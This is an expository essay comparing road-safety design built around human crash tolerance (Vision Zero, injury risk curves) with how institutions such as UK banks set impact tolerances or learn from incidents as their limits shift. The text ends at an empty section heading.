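# Whether institutions have stable tolerance limits comparable to the human body

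## How road safety sets limits from the human body

A tolerance limit is the load beyond which a body or an institution suffers serious harm or stops doing its job. The load might be crash force on a pedestrian's leg, patients at a hospital, withdrawals from a bank, or attacks on a power grid. The margin is the gap between the present load and the limit. Since the 1990s, road engineers, first in Sweden and then elsewhere, have set speeds and laid out roads around the human body's tolerance limit, because they expect drivers to keep making mistakes and bodies to remain as easily injured as they are now. This is tolerance-first design, which means fixing the limit in advance and then building so that foreseeable loads stay below it.

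Hospitals, banks, governments, armies and power grids may not have limits steady enough to base rules on, as road safety does with the limits of the human body. One response is to set a limit anyway and hold the institution to it. Another is to learn from incidents, on the grounds that the limit shifts with every reform, budget cut and attack. A third is to keep measuring the limit as it moves. To judge between these responses, it helps to know how steady the body's limit is and how engineers use data on injuries to set speed limits.

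### Ranking crashes and rating roads

The older way to make a road network safer relies on crash records. An authority counts the crashes on each stretch of road, ranks the stretches, and spends its money on those with the most crashes. The European Union's *Directive 2008/96/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) directed investment to the sections with the highest concentration of accidents or the most scope for reducing them. With this approach, people have to get hurt at a place before it becomes a priority, and a quiet road with a lethal layout can go for years without a crash.

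In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road safety bill based on Vision Zero, the aim that eventually nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) explain the engineering behind it. They assume that accidents will continue, and they consider the worst injury an accident could cause at each place. Their rule is that "no foreseeable accident should be more severe than the tolerance of the human", meaning that none should cause an injury with long-term loss of health. By this standard a safe junction may well have more collisions than the one it replaces, as long as none of them can cause such an injury. Speed must therefore be limited to suit the existing roads and vehicles, and a country that wants faster traffic must first pay for roads and vehicles that make the higher speed survivable.

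Engineers now call this the Safe System approach. In practice it means inspecting roads as well as counting crashes. Tingvall and Haworth proposed rating each road on its roadsides, lane separation, junctions and provision for unprotected users, whether or not anyone had crashed there. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1936 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) later took a similar approach, requiring member states to assess their main roads "primarily" by examining their design and secondarily by analysing the sections where serious accidents cluster.

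So crash records became secondary but remained in use. American practice is similar. *Integrating the Safe System Approach with the Highway Safety Improvement Program* (Finkel, McCormick and colleagues, 2020), written for the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a method in which engineers use past crashes to identify which road layouts produce which kinds of crash, then treat every site with those layouts, including sites where no crash has happened.

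### Measuring what a body survives

Researchers cannot test living people to the breaking point, so they estimate it by testing volunteers below it and cadavers above it. Colonel John Stapp of the US Air Force underwent a deceleration of more than 40 times the force of gravity, by the Stapp Association's account, and volunteers in his later car-crash programme tested seat belts at up to 28 times. Salon's *I was a human crash-test dummy* (1999) describes how researchers at Wayne State University in the 1960s tested a volunteer up to the hardest blow he could endure, then used cadavers to test blows hard enough to break bones.

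The National Academies' *Injury Biomechanics Research and the Prevention of Impact Injury* describes a gap in each source of injury data. Regulations keep volunteers below the threshold of pain. Cadavers have the right shape and material but no working nervous system or heartbeat, while anaesthetised animals have both but are not human. Falls and real crashes involve living humans and extreme forces, but investigators have to reconstruct the force afterwards.

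A recent experiment shows how broken bones become a number. At the University of Virginia Hanggi, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Female and Combined Male–Female Injury Risk Functions for the Anterior Pelvis*, worked with the pelvises of ten women who had died. They separated each pelvis into its two wings and drove seat-belt webbing down onto each wing at about a metre per second. Fourteen of the twenty wings broke at a force the researchers could read off exactly, the weakest at about 1,100 newtons and the strongest at about 8,800. With the other six, the webbing tore first or the test reached the end of its range, so all anyone knew was that the bone had withstood at least so much. Statisticians call such observations censored, and a Weibull survival model, borrowed from the study of how long things last, can use both kinds. Adding earlier results from 22 male wings, the team arrived at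 this formula for the probability that a force of *F* newtons breaks the bone:

P(fracture) = 1 − exp[−(*F*/*λ*)^1.877], where *λ* = exp(9.810 − 0.020 × age)

This is an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of a given injury as a function of crash force or, in other studies, impact speed. For a 30-year-old, *λ* is about 10,000 newtons, and the probability of fracture reaches 10% at roughly 3,000 newtons, compared with about 1,350 for a 70-year-old. Age was the only characteristic with a statistically significant effect, though the sample was fairly small. The team detected no effect of sex, height or weight.

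The curve also shows how people differ. Where it reaches 10%, one person in ten has a limit below that force. Pelvises break at different forces, so somebody has to choose a point on the curve to design for. The usual choice is a 10% risk of an injury of grade 3 or worse on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) explains that this choice is partly practical, because serious injuries at low speeds are so few that the bottom end of the curve is unreliable. The charity acknowledges that some people will still die at speeds that meet the standard.

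### From tolerance to a speed limit

Tingvall and Haworth assumed well-designed cars and universal seat belt use. They allowed 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 where one car can hit another side-on, 70 where cars can meet head-on, and 100 or more where the only possible crash is with the roadside. According to the European Commission's *Designing to keep injury severity low*, Dutch road safety policy later followed the same speeds.

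In 2023 Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, a group of seven Swedish road safety experts, recalculated speed limits in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*. They assumed that every motor vehicle would be of model year 2030 or later, which they expect to be true on Swedish roads by about 2050. For each type of collision, they agreed on the impact speed that would leave a very low risk of death or serious injury, then added the speed that automatic braking could be relied on to remove before impact.

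When two equal cars collide head-on at equal speeds, both stop almost completely, so each occupant's velocity changes by about the full impact speed of their own car. The force on the occupant depends on the distance over which they come to rest. From 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second), stopping over 0.7 metres means an average deceleration of about 20 times gravity, and stopping over half that distance means about 40. Crumple zones and belts lengthen the stopping distance. The Swedish group judged that by 2030 they would do this well enough for a 60 km/h impact to leave the occupants without serious injury. Automatic emergency braking should slow a car travelling at 80 km/h to 60 before impact. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so for a 1,500 kg car this braking cuts the energy from about 370 kilojoules to 208, a reduction of more than two-fifths. The permitted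 travelling speed is therefore 80 km/h.

The speed limit has to be lower when the oncoming vehicle is a lorry, although the car occupant's tolerance is the same. The lorry barely slows in the collision, so the car's velocity changes by nearly the whole closing speed. To keep that change to 60 km/h, each vehicle can be travelling at only 30 km/h at impact. If each slows by 20 km/h before the collision, the limit is 50 km/h.

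| Situation | Tingvall and Haworth (km/h) | Rizzi and colleagues, model year 2030 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and cars mix | 30 | 5–7 in pedestrian areas or beside parked cars; 40 in other urban streets with clear sightlines |
| Side impacts possible at junctions | 50 | 40–60, depending on differences in vehicle mass |
| Head-on impacts possible | 70 | 50–80 |
| Continuous barriers, no side or head-on impacts | 100+ | 100+ |

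Most of the difference between the two columns comes from changes in vehicle technology. The 1999 calculation treated travelling speed and impact speed as the same, because no ordinary car braked by itself. The newer calculation assumes cars that brake automatically and limit their speed so that they can stop within the range of their sensors. Rizzi and colleagues write that human crash tolerance "will always be the ultimate boundary condition".

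Their figures are, as they say, a forecast by consensus. They cite American crash data in which the risk of serious injury in a head-on collision reaches 10% at 53 km/h per car, so the 60 km/h they allow depends on cars becoming safer. The Road Safety Foundation, advising on British roads as they are, recommends traffic speeds of no more than 30 mph (48 km/h) where cars can meet head-on, and 20 mph (32 km/h) where the traffic includes heavy goods vehicles. The same principle thus produces 48 km/h in one country and 80 km/h in another, mostly because the experts who chose the higher figure had future cars in mind rather than today's.

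The pedestrian row has a different history. Its tolerable impact speed fell from 30 km/h to zero, although pedestrians had not become more fragile. The later group decided that no collision with a car is harmless, since even a slow one can throw a person to the ground, and so designed for no contact. The table lists 40 km/h as an acceptable speed near people on foot because a car travelling at that speed should be able to stop before hitting them.

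### How fixed the body's limit is

The body's limit will be much the same when a road wears out as when it opened, and this is the kind of stability that matters most to an engineer. The limit varies a good deal in other ways. According to the National Academies' chapter, the threshold of injury "is not fixed" and may shift with age, sex, body size, bone disease and alcohol, among other factors. Tolerance can differ from one test to the next even in the same person.

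Tolerance to impact varies most visibly with age. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 crashes in which investigators had estimated the impact speed from the scene, onboard recorders or how far the pedestrian was thrown. Across the sample, the risk of serious injury or death reached 10% at 24 km/h. Applying their published formula to different ages, with everything else held at the average, gives a 10% risk at about 29 km/h for a 25-year-old and about 13 km/h for a 75-year-old. A 30 km/h limit therefore protects the younger person much better. Rizzi and colleagues acknowledge a similar disparity among car occupants, saying that their proposed speeds should hold for the population at large but that the very old will still run a higher risk.

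Estimates of the body's limit have changed more than the limit itself. Early studies put a pedestrian's risk of death at 60 km/h at 80 to 90%. Rosén, Stigson and Sander reviewed the field in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* and found that every paper written before 2000 had used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries. Suppose 10 of every 100 pedestrian crashes in a country are fatal, but researchers have records of only 20 crashes, 3 of them fatal. They would calculate a risk of 15% instead of the true 10%. Weighting the cases to match national statistics removes this bias. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) report in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* that, after this correction, the estimated risk at 60 km/h was about 20%.

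Estimates still differed after that correction. Hussain and colleagues pooled twenty studies and found a 10% risk of death at 37 km/h and a 50% risk at 59 km/h. These risks are well above the corrected figure, possibly because fifteen of the studies had not reweighted their data. Monfort and Mueller, who did reweight, found a 10% risk at 50 km/h, and they cite German data that put it at 56 km/h.

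The revision matters for anyone hoping to apply the method elsewhere. Tolerance-first design lets an engineer lower the speed at a crossing before anyone dies there, but the figure the engineer relies on comes in large part from deaths at other crossings. Tests on cadavers and volunteers can measure the strength of a pelvis. To learn how often a 40 km/h collision kills in ordinary traffic, with its mixture of ages, vehicles and angles, researchers needed data on thousands of crashes and had to work out which ones were missing from their files.

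### The design rule and what it needs

Put as an inequality, the rule is

*L*max ≤ *T*p

where *L*max is the largest foreseeable load and *T*p is the tolerance limit of the person at a chosen percentile of fragility. With the 10% convention, *p* is 10: one person in ten would suffer serious injury at a lower load than *T*p. The margin at the worst moment is *T*p − *L*max, and the designer's job is to keep it from going negative. When it would, there are two kinds of remedy. Lower speeds, barriers and automatic brakes reduce the load that arrives. Belts and helmets let the same person come through a harder crash.

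For an institution, *T* is the load beyond which it suffers serious harm or stops doing its job, so setting *T* requires deciding what the job is and which harm counts. A hospital may keep admitting patients long after the added crowding has begun to cause deaths, so its limit for safe care is lower than its limit for closing its doors. Road safety limits also depend on which harm is chosen. In Monfort and Mueller's data, there is an even chance of a moderate injury at 35 km/h, a serious injury at 49 km/h and death at 68 km/h. Someone must also choose the percentile, *p*. With several hundred hospitals, *p* can refer to the most fragile tenth, but a country has only one government, so *p* can refer only to that government on its worse days.

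Four conditions make the inequality usable on roads, and an institution may fail any of them.

A load can be compared with a limit only if both are measured in the same unit. In the laboratory, both are measured in newtons. Road safety uses speed in km/h as a proxy for force, but the risk at a given speed also depends on the vehicle. Monfort and Mueller estimate that a 56 km/h impact gives a pedestrian a 52% risk of serious injury or death if the vehicle has the bonnet height of a typical American car, and about 90% if it has that of a typical pickup. A hospital's load is measured in patients, but its limit depends on nurses, beds, oxygen and how ill the patients are. Trust in a bank has no agreed unit. UK financial regulators use time instead, defining a firm's "impact tolerance" as the longest disruption to a service that it may allow.

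The limit must also hardly change over the life of the design. The people using today's roads in 2050 will be somewhat older on average, but their bones will be like ours. An institution's limit can change much faster. If a hospital loses a tenth of its nurses, its limit is different the next month, and a central bank can change how large a run a commercial bank survives with one announcement. Loads also change institutions. Staff who have come through one bad winter may cope better with the next, or they may resign.

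Researchers must also be able to measure the limit without destroying what it is meant to protect. In road safety they can use cadavers, crash dummies and data from many real accidents, but they cannot load a banking system until it breaks. Drills and stress tests, like the volunteer experiments, stop well short of failure, so the breaking point has to be extrapolated. Past collapses resemble the crash files and carry the same bias, because institutions that failed are studied much more than those that withstood an equal load. Collapses are also far rarer than car crashes, and a bank that failed in the 1930s is a poor model for one today.

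Finally, the method requires that nobody is looking for the limit. Crashes are not aimed at the passenger with the weakest pelvis, and publishing a risk curve does not make them more severe. But depositors who believe that a bank can meet only the first third of withdrawals have a reason to be in that third. An army, a hacker or a hostile state that learns where a system gives way can bring its load to exactly that point. Someone who knows *T* can then choose *L*max, so an engineer can no longer estimate it as they would for traffic, from speeds and masses.

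## The case for setting an institution's limit first

In road safety, tolerance-first design bases its limit on what the people on the road can withstand. A bank or hospital can set its limit the same way, based on what the people who depend on it can withstand, without first knowing the institution's own breaking point.

### Limits that belong to the people served

A person without drinking water is in danger within a few days. Someone with type 1 diabetes who runs out of insulin can be seriously ill in a day or so. These limits come from physiology, so they are about as stable as the strength of a pelvis, and they don't depend on how many pumping stations the water company has. A government can tell the company to restore supply or send tankers within a set number of hours, and leave it to the company to work out which failures might last longer. The load (how long the interruption lasts)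 and the limit (how long a person can go without) are also both measured in hours.

Tolerance for a payment outage is less tied to physiology. How long a household can manage without its bank depends on when the rent is due and whether it has cash or a second account. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, gives a fictional example in *Building operational resilience* (2021). An electronic-money company has more than eight million retail customers, who can reach their accounts only through a phone app. Some have no card, so they can't get at their money when the app fails. The company sets the longest tolerable outage at two hours. If it gave those customers a card that worked in cash machines, they could wait longer. Their limit therefore depends partly on their alternatives, and it falls as shops stop taking cash, but that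 happens over years, while an institution's own limit can change within a month.

### Limits of the people on the staff

The people who run an institution have physical limits. A nurse or a payments engineer who has been awake for twenty-four hours makes more mistakes than one who has slept, and nobody can listen properly to two callers at once. New management and new equipment hardly change this. Lawmakers rely on these limits when they cap the hours of lorry drivers and airline pilots. They base the cap on what people in general can do, without waiting for each company to have an accident.

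These limits apply to individuals, but an institution's capacity also depends on how many people it has. Another of the FCA's fictional firms handles insurance claims with 180 call handlers working seven-hour shifts, which gives it 1,260 hours of call handling a day. If ordinary calls take up 80% of that time, the handlers have 252 spare hours a day. They would need eight days to clear 2,016 hours of calls left waiting by a two-day outage, or three days with 60 more handlers. The FCA's firm finds in a test that it has too few people to deal with the backlog, and plans to bring in and train extra handlers straight after an outage.

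No handler in this example works faster or longer than before, yet the firm recovers in less than half the time. A regulator can therefore use human limits to work out how many people a given load requires, which is enough to set rules on shifts and minimum staffing. But human limits do not give the institution as a whole a fixed limit, because it can hire or dismiss people, or replace some of them with AI.

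### Holding a limit still by rule

A regulator can also make a limit stable by declaring it. If a bank must restore a service within twenty-four hours, that limit stays the same even if the bank replaces every computer it owns. The declared figure then plays the same role as human crash tolerance in the Swedish calculations. In *What will operational resilience look like going forward?*, a speech on behalf of the UK's banking supervisors, Mackinnon (2022) told firms that there were "many roads to resilience". Supervisors cared less about which one a firm took than about whether it could stay within its limits.

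A declared limit stays fixed only while the people who declared it leave it alone. A board can relax a deadline in an afternoon, but it can't change how much force a human pelvis can withstand. The rule provides a fixed target for investment, and a bank planning a new data centre needs that target to last at least as long as the building work.

The UK has tried this across its financial sector. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, published a discussion paper in 2018 and final rules in March 2021. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could stay within their limits. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint summary of the policy, assumes that disruptions will occur, much as Tingvall and Haworth assumed that crashes would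 continue.

The limit is the impact tolerance, which the FCA defines as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service", measured by a length of time and any other relevant metric. A firm must set it at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to "any one or more" of its clients, or put the stability of the financial system or the orderly working of markets at risk. Read literally, this is stricter than the 10% convention in road safety, because the risk of intolerable harm to a single client is enough to set the limit. The FCA decided against separate tolerances for vulnerable customers, but told firms to consider those customers when setting the main one.

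### One payment service, step by step

Consider a hypothetical high-street bank whose customers send money through Faster Payments, the UK system for near-immediate transfers between accounts.

The bank begins by identifying its important business services. Each must deliver something to identifiable users outside the bank, so sending a Faster Payment counts but payroll does not, however much the bank depends on it. The bank may not leave Faster Payments off its list on the grounds that customers could go to a competitor during an outage. Some firms had reasoned this way, and the FCA objected in *Operational resilience*, its 2024 review of firms' preparations.

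Next the bank sets an impact tolerance. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2022) suggests that the bank assume the service is down for some period, judge the consequences, and consider a longer period if they are tolerable. The bank must ignore what caused the outage and how likely it was. It must also choose a figure that holds at busy times, such as payday. Suppose it decides that customers could suffer intolerable harm after 24 hours, and that the bank's soundness would be at risk after two days. It needs both figures, because the FCA is responsible for customers and the PRA for soundness. But it can concentrate on the shorter one if it shows that its plans also work for the longer.

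Then the bank maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information the service needs. It follows a payment from the customer's phone through the login, the fraud check and the ledger to the connection with other banks. If no payment can leave without the fraud check, the map should include the fraud team's systems, even though customers never see them. It should also include a cloud supplier and the two engineers who know how to rebuild the ledger, and the bank needs a plan for when both engineers are ill. According to the FCA, firms that had made such maps before the Covid-19 pandemic could identify their key workers more quickly when it came. The bank is still responsible for staying within tolerance if the cloud supplier fails.

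The bank now tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios. Say that attackers corrupt the ledger, and the bank finds in an exercise that it needs 20 hours to restore a clean copy. That is less than 24, but payments have been piling up in the meantime. Let *a* be the number of payments customers request each hour, *c* the number the bank can process each hour after it restarts, and *R* the hours it is down. If requests arrive steadily and wait in a queue, the backlog at restart is *aR*, and it shrinks by *c* − *a* each hour. The total disruption is

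*D* = *R* + *aR*/(*c* − *a*) = *Rc*/(*c* − *a*)

If the bank can process payments at three times the normal rate, *D* is 1.5 × *R*, or 30 hours, which exceeds the bank's tolerance by six hours. To stay within its 24-hour tolerance, the bank would have to restart within 16 hours. This is why the FCA distinguishes an impact tolerance from a recovery time objective, which is the time a firm allows itself to get a system running again. The objective usually has to be much shorter than the tolerance.

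Finally, the bank repairs the weakness. It could keep the 20-hour restart and process payments at six times the normal rate, which would bring the disruption to 24 hours, leaving no margin. If it instead used a standby data centre to cut the restart to 12 hours, the disruption would fall to 18. The bank then repeats the test to check the repair, and its board approves a written self-assessment of what the tests found and what remains to be done. The FCA's fictional electronic-money company instead adds a website as a second route to customers' accounts and looks for alternative cloud suppliers with data centres spread over a wider area.

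This example involves two limits. The bank chose the first, 24 hours, by thinking about its customers. The second is the bank's own tolerance limit, the severity of attack that would keep the service down for longer than 24 hours, and the bank can find it only by testing. The FCA advises firms to increase the severity of their tests step by step until they can no longer stay within tolerance. Setting the customers' limit first defines what counts as failure in these tests, but the bank still has to test for its own limit, which may change with the next software update.

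### A limit for the whole payment system

The bank also faces a limit that it did not choose. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the whole financial system, expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due (the value date), even in a severe but plausible disruption. Suppose the bank's outage begins at noon and it clears the backlog by eleven the next morning. It has met its own 24-hour limit, but any critical payment in the backlog that was due on the first day is late.

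The committee updated this tolerance after a cyber stress test in 2022, and it allows for cases where restoring the service is impossible or would do more damage, such as when a restart might spread a virus. Firms should then have another way to limit the harm. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* gives the example of an overdraft, which would let customers keep buying things when a payment has not gone through. The overdraft lengthens the time customers can manage while the payment system is still broken, much as a seat belt helps an occupant withstand a harder crash.

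### What the FCA found in March 2026

A year after the deadline, the FCA published *Operational resilience* (2026), its conclusions from reading firms' annual self-assessments. It describes strong engagement and good progress. Firms had paid for standby data centres and for backups that nobody can alter, and some had run joint tests with their suppliers. But the FCA also recognised that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance in some scenarios, particularly a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier. Both are plausible, and the regulator pointed to outages in 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and to attacks on the carmaker Jaguar and the retailers M&S and the Co-op.

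The FCA did not say how many firms it meant by "many", and it relied on firms' own written accounts, some of which were very short. Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the detailed findings, reports that certain firms claimed they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this enough. The FCA doubted whether their boards had good grounds for approving that claim.

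None of this shows that the limits were wrong. Customers need to pay their rent on time even when a cloud supplier fails. Because the limits were already in place, the FCA could point to a shortfall before it had hurt anyone, whereas an authority that only counted outages would have had to wait for one. But five years after the final rules, many firms were still not ready for the worst scenarios. A road authority that finds a junction too dangerous can lower the speed limit there the same week, but a bank cannot rebuild its cloud supplier or limit an attack to what it can withstand.

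The regulators have since asked for more preparation but kept the basic scheme. In November 2026 they proposed guidance on preparing for and recovering from cyberattacks, according to Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026). The Bank of England, which also runs exercises for the whole sector, will include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

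### A measurement or a policy choice

Choosing a 10% risk of serious injury as the limit is also a policy decision, but the people who made it could use an injury risk curve. Nobody has drawn a similar curve for customers who lose access to their bank, so an impact tolerance set in hours is still a judgement about harm. To draw one, researchers would need to record how many people missed rent or went without food after outages of six hours, a day and three days, and weight the results as Rosén and colleagues advised for pedestrians.

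Firms' judgements differed widely when they first had to make them. In spring 2022 David Bailey, who led the PRA's supervision of banks and building societies, called the range of tolerances that firms had submitted for payment services "surprisingly wide". Firms that listed Faster Payments and CHAPS, the UK's system for high-value payments, separately typically allowed 24 hours for each before customers or markets would suffer intolerably. Their estimates of when an outage would endanger the firm itself ranged from two days to two weeks.

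Part of the spread may reflect real differences between firms, since a bank with large reserves and patient corporate clients can survive a longer outage than a small one. But the pattern fits the argument that limits belong to the people an institution serves. Firms roughly agreed on how long customers could wait, while their estimates of how long they themselves could last varied by a factor of seven. Estimates for international payments differed similarly, at 24 to 48 hours for customers or markets and 24 hours to two weeks for the firm. This is weak evidence at best, since firms may have agreed on 24 hours because it is a round number.

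Each firm's board initially decides what harm is intolerable. During the consultation, respondents asked the FCA to define the term and publish benchmarks. The regulator declined, saying that intolerable harm varies between firms and sectors and that firms are best placed to judge it. It listed factors to consider, such as the number of customers affected and their financial losses, and advised that intolerable harm is harm from which customers cannot easily recover.

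In *Operational resilience*, a speech to the banking industry, Nelson (2021) defended setting an institution's limit first. Nelson argued that firms asking for detailed rules want a "safe harbour", a list of steps that would protect them from criticism once completed. Such a list might satisfy a regulator, but it would do little to prevent an outage, because the risk keeps changing and some of it comes from people trying to do harm. Nelson also pointed out that the Bank of England can lend to a bank that runs out of money but cannot run one whose computers have failed.

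This is a better argument for letting firms choose their own equipment and procedures than for letting them choose their own limits. In Sweden, parliament decided how much road injury was tolerable when it adopted Vision Zero, rather than leaving that to carmakers. Bank customers are in a weaker position. The regulator can challenge a board's limit on their behalf, and the Financial Policy Committee sets its own limit for critical payments. A Bank of England official quoted in PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* said that the companies running payment systems should involve their participants and the wider market more when they work out their tolerances.

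Firms that choose their own limits may also be tempted to set ones they can already meet. A bank that needs three days to restore a service has a reason to conclude that its customers can wait four. The regulators have tried to prevent this by separating the limit from the firm's ability to meet it. The PRA tells firms to disregard the cause and likelihood of an outage, so a firm cannot argue that a strict limit is unnecessary because long outages are rare. The FCA says that firms must decide which services are important without considering how well they could recover them. Supervisors also compare similar firms and ask those with unusual limits to justify them. Two years after Bailey's speech, however, the FCA was still finding a wide range of tolerances, with little explanation of how firms had set them.

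A firm that accepts a strict limit can still make it easier to meet by testing against mild scenarios. The regulators replied in 2021 that their interests and the firms' should coincide, because a board that prepares only for small shocks is taking risks with its own business. This is partly true, but the firm does not bear the whole cost of an outage. A customer who misses a rent payment may never recover the loss from the bank. Some firms' claims that they could recover from anything also suggest that self-interest is not always enough. However, the FCA reported in 2026 that many firms would struggle to stay within their limits, which suggests that most had not picked limits they could already meet. Many of the limits appear to be stricter than firms can yet meet, at least for severe cyberattacks and supplier failures.

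## The case for learning from incidents because limits move

An institution's limit can shift with something as small as a software update. Several writers on safety therefore conclude that institutions should rely less on limits set in advance and more on incident learning, which means using past failures to identify and correct dangers.

A limit measured in advance can soon be too high, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an institution's limit rises or falls by about 10% in a typical year, each year's change is independent of the last, and designers allow loads up to 90% of the limit they measured. If the changes follow a normal distribution, the limit has a 16% chance of being below the permitted load after one year. A hospital wing can easily take four years to plan and build. Because independent changes add up with the square root of time, the typical change over those four years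 is 20%, and the chance rises to 31%.

### Wildavsky's two strategies

The best-known version of the argument is in *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the Berkeley political scientist Wildavsky, who contrasted anticipation with resilience. In a passage quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, Wildavsky described anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience means learning from error how to recover in better shape. Wildavsky also called the two strategies "trial without error" and "trial and error", and thought the second was usually better.

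A health ministry that relies on anticipation lists the emergencies it expects and buys equipment for each. If the next emergency is not on the list, much of that equipment goes unused. A ministry that relies on resilience keeps money and versatile staff in reserve, and changes its practice after each emergency. It will be less ready for an emergency that was expected, but it can use its reserves to respond to others. It also builds adaptive capacity, the ability to change rules, staff, equipment or habits so that later shocks do less harm.

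Wildavsky also held that every safety measure reduces one danger but increases another. A hospital that closes a ward to stop an infection, for example, has fewer beds for people waiting in the emergency department. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, adds that richer people can afford better food, safer neighbourhoods and more visits to the doctor, so an expensive regulation may cause more deaths than it prevents by making people poorer. That argument counts only against costly precautions, not cheap ones such as a lower speed limit outside a school.

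### How a limit falls without anyone noticing

Prediction would be difficult even if limits were fixed. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist Holling (1973) explained how a limit can move while everything looks normal. From 1898 to 1940, fishermen took around six million pounds of lake trout a year from Lake Michigan. Catches rose for four years, then collapsed, and by the 1950s the trout were close to extinction there.

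According to the explanation Holling reports, the trigger was the sea lamprey, a foreign predator that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built. There were very few lampreys at the time, but fishermen were probably already taking as many trout as the population could replace. Fishing had also left a younger population, in which a slight rise in deaths can start a collapse. The trout could once have withstood the extra deaths the lampreys caused. Holling thought that without the lampreys, something else would have set off the collapse, such as a change in the climate or a new competitor.

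Holling pictured a system like this as a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. A ball that gets a small push rolls back to the bottom, and one that gets a large enough push goes out through the gap. He called the range of positions from which the ball returns a "domain of attraction", and its edge corresponds to a tolerance limit. Slow changes such as decades of fishing cut the slice deeper, so a smaller push sends the ball out, even though the ball at rest looks the same as before.

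The spruce budworm, an insect that kills balsam fir in eastern Canada, shows the same effect in a cycle. Holling counted six outbreaks since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks, birds and other natural enemies keep the budworm rare. Once the fir has matured, a run of dry years lets the insects multiply faster than their enemies can eat them, but a drought in a young forest doesn't cause an outbreak. An official who worked out how much drought the forest could tolerate when the trees were young would have the wrong figure thirty years later, even though the drought and the insect were the same.

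Holling concluded that managers should begin with "not the presumption of sufficient knowledge, but the recognition of our ignorance", keep their options open, and build systems that can absorb kinds of events they have not predicted. His ideas spread well beyond ecology. Lindseth, in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research*, traces the use of resilience as a goal for critical infrastructure back to Holling's paper.

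The trout fishery, however, is weak evidence for learning from incidents. Catches were ordinary for more than forty years, with no small collapse from which anyone could have learned. A quick correction might not have helped either. Lake Erie's herring crashed in the 1920s and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling admitted that his examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. People in an institution can also notice that staff are leaving and hire more. As in the fishery, an institution's limit could fall without anyone noticing, but Holling's paper gives no way to tell how often that happens to banks or hospitals.

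Some of Holling's evidence does favour exposure to shocks. In a survey covering thirty years of Canada's major forest insects, populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived the extremes, while those in mild climates were steadier and coped less well with a rare bad year. But Holling attributed the difference to evolution, a kind of trial and error in which poorly adapted individuals die, and an institution would want to learn with smaller losses.

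### Stretching beyond the plan

An institution can prepare to go past its limit even if it cannot know where that limit will be next year. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, calls this graceful extensibility, a system's ability to extend its capacity when surprises push it beyond the range it planned for. The opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the edge of that range. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), Woods distinguishes graceful extensibility from rebound, the recovery after a shock, and from robustness, the ability to absorb a wider range of shocks.

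Suppose two hospitals have each planned for 40 casualties from a major accident, and 60 arrive at each. Staff at the first follow the plan until the beds run out, and the last 20 patients wait in ambulances. Staff at the second put ventilators in the recovery rooms, postpone operations and ask ward nurses to look after more patients each. This creates surge capacity, extra capacity added at short notice, usually with some loss of quality. An inspector who counted beds before the accident would not have found any difference between the two hospitals.

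Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. It follows that no institution can fit its surroundings permanently. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, he described a system as successful within an envelope and said, "The boundaries move. They're not static." He set out the theory as ten "proto-theorems", which he said needed empirical testing.

Woods's theory still requires a good deal of preparation. He writes that the ability to stretch has to exist before anyone needs it, and that it can grow or decay over time. In slides from a talk, Woods (2019) refers to "preparatory investments". In *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, he warns that an organisation that misses the signs of shrinking adaptive capacity is open to sudden collapse. So the second hospital needed ward nurses who already knew how to look after a ventilated patient. Its managers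 must have decided how many to train, and for that they needed some idea of how many casualties might come. A hospital that can stretch from 40 patients to 60 also has a limit, which is harder to find than the number of beds.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give resilience a similar priority in dealing with AI. They call it the most neglected of the defences against AI risks and want it to become central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, as only one part of the defence, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Their argument is for resilience in general, so it would support spare equipment or a declared limit as readily as learning from incidents. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI advances, and if they are right, institutions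 may be slow to act on what they learn from incidents.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, has an example that more directly supports learning from incidents. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, had a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tests could not reproduce all the conditions in which doctors would use the tool, so its real limits became clear only after doctors used it with patients.

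### Errors that nobody survives

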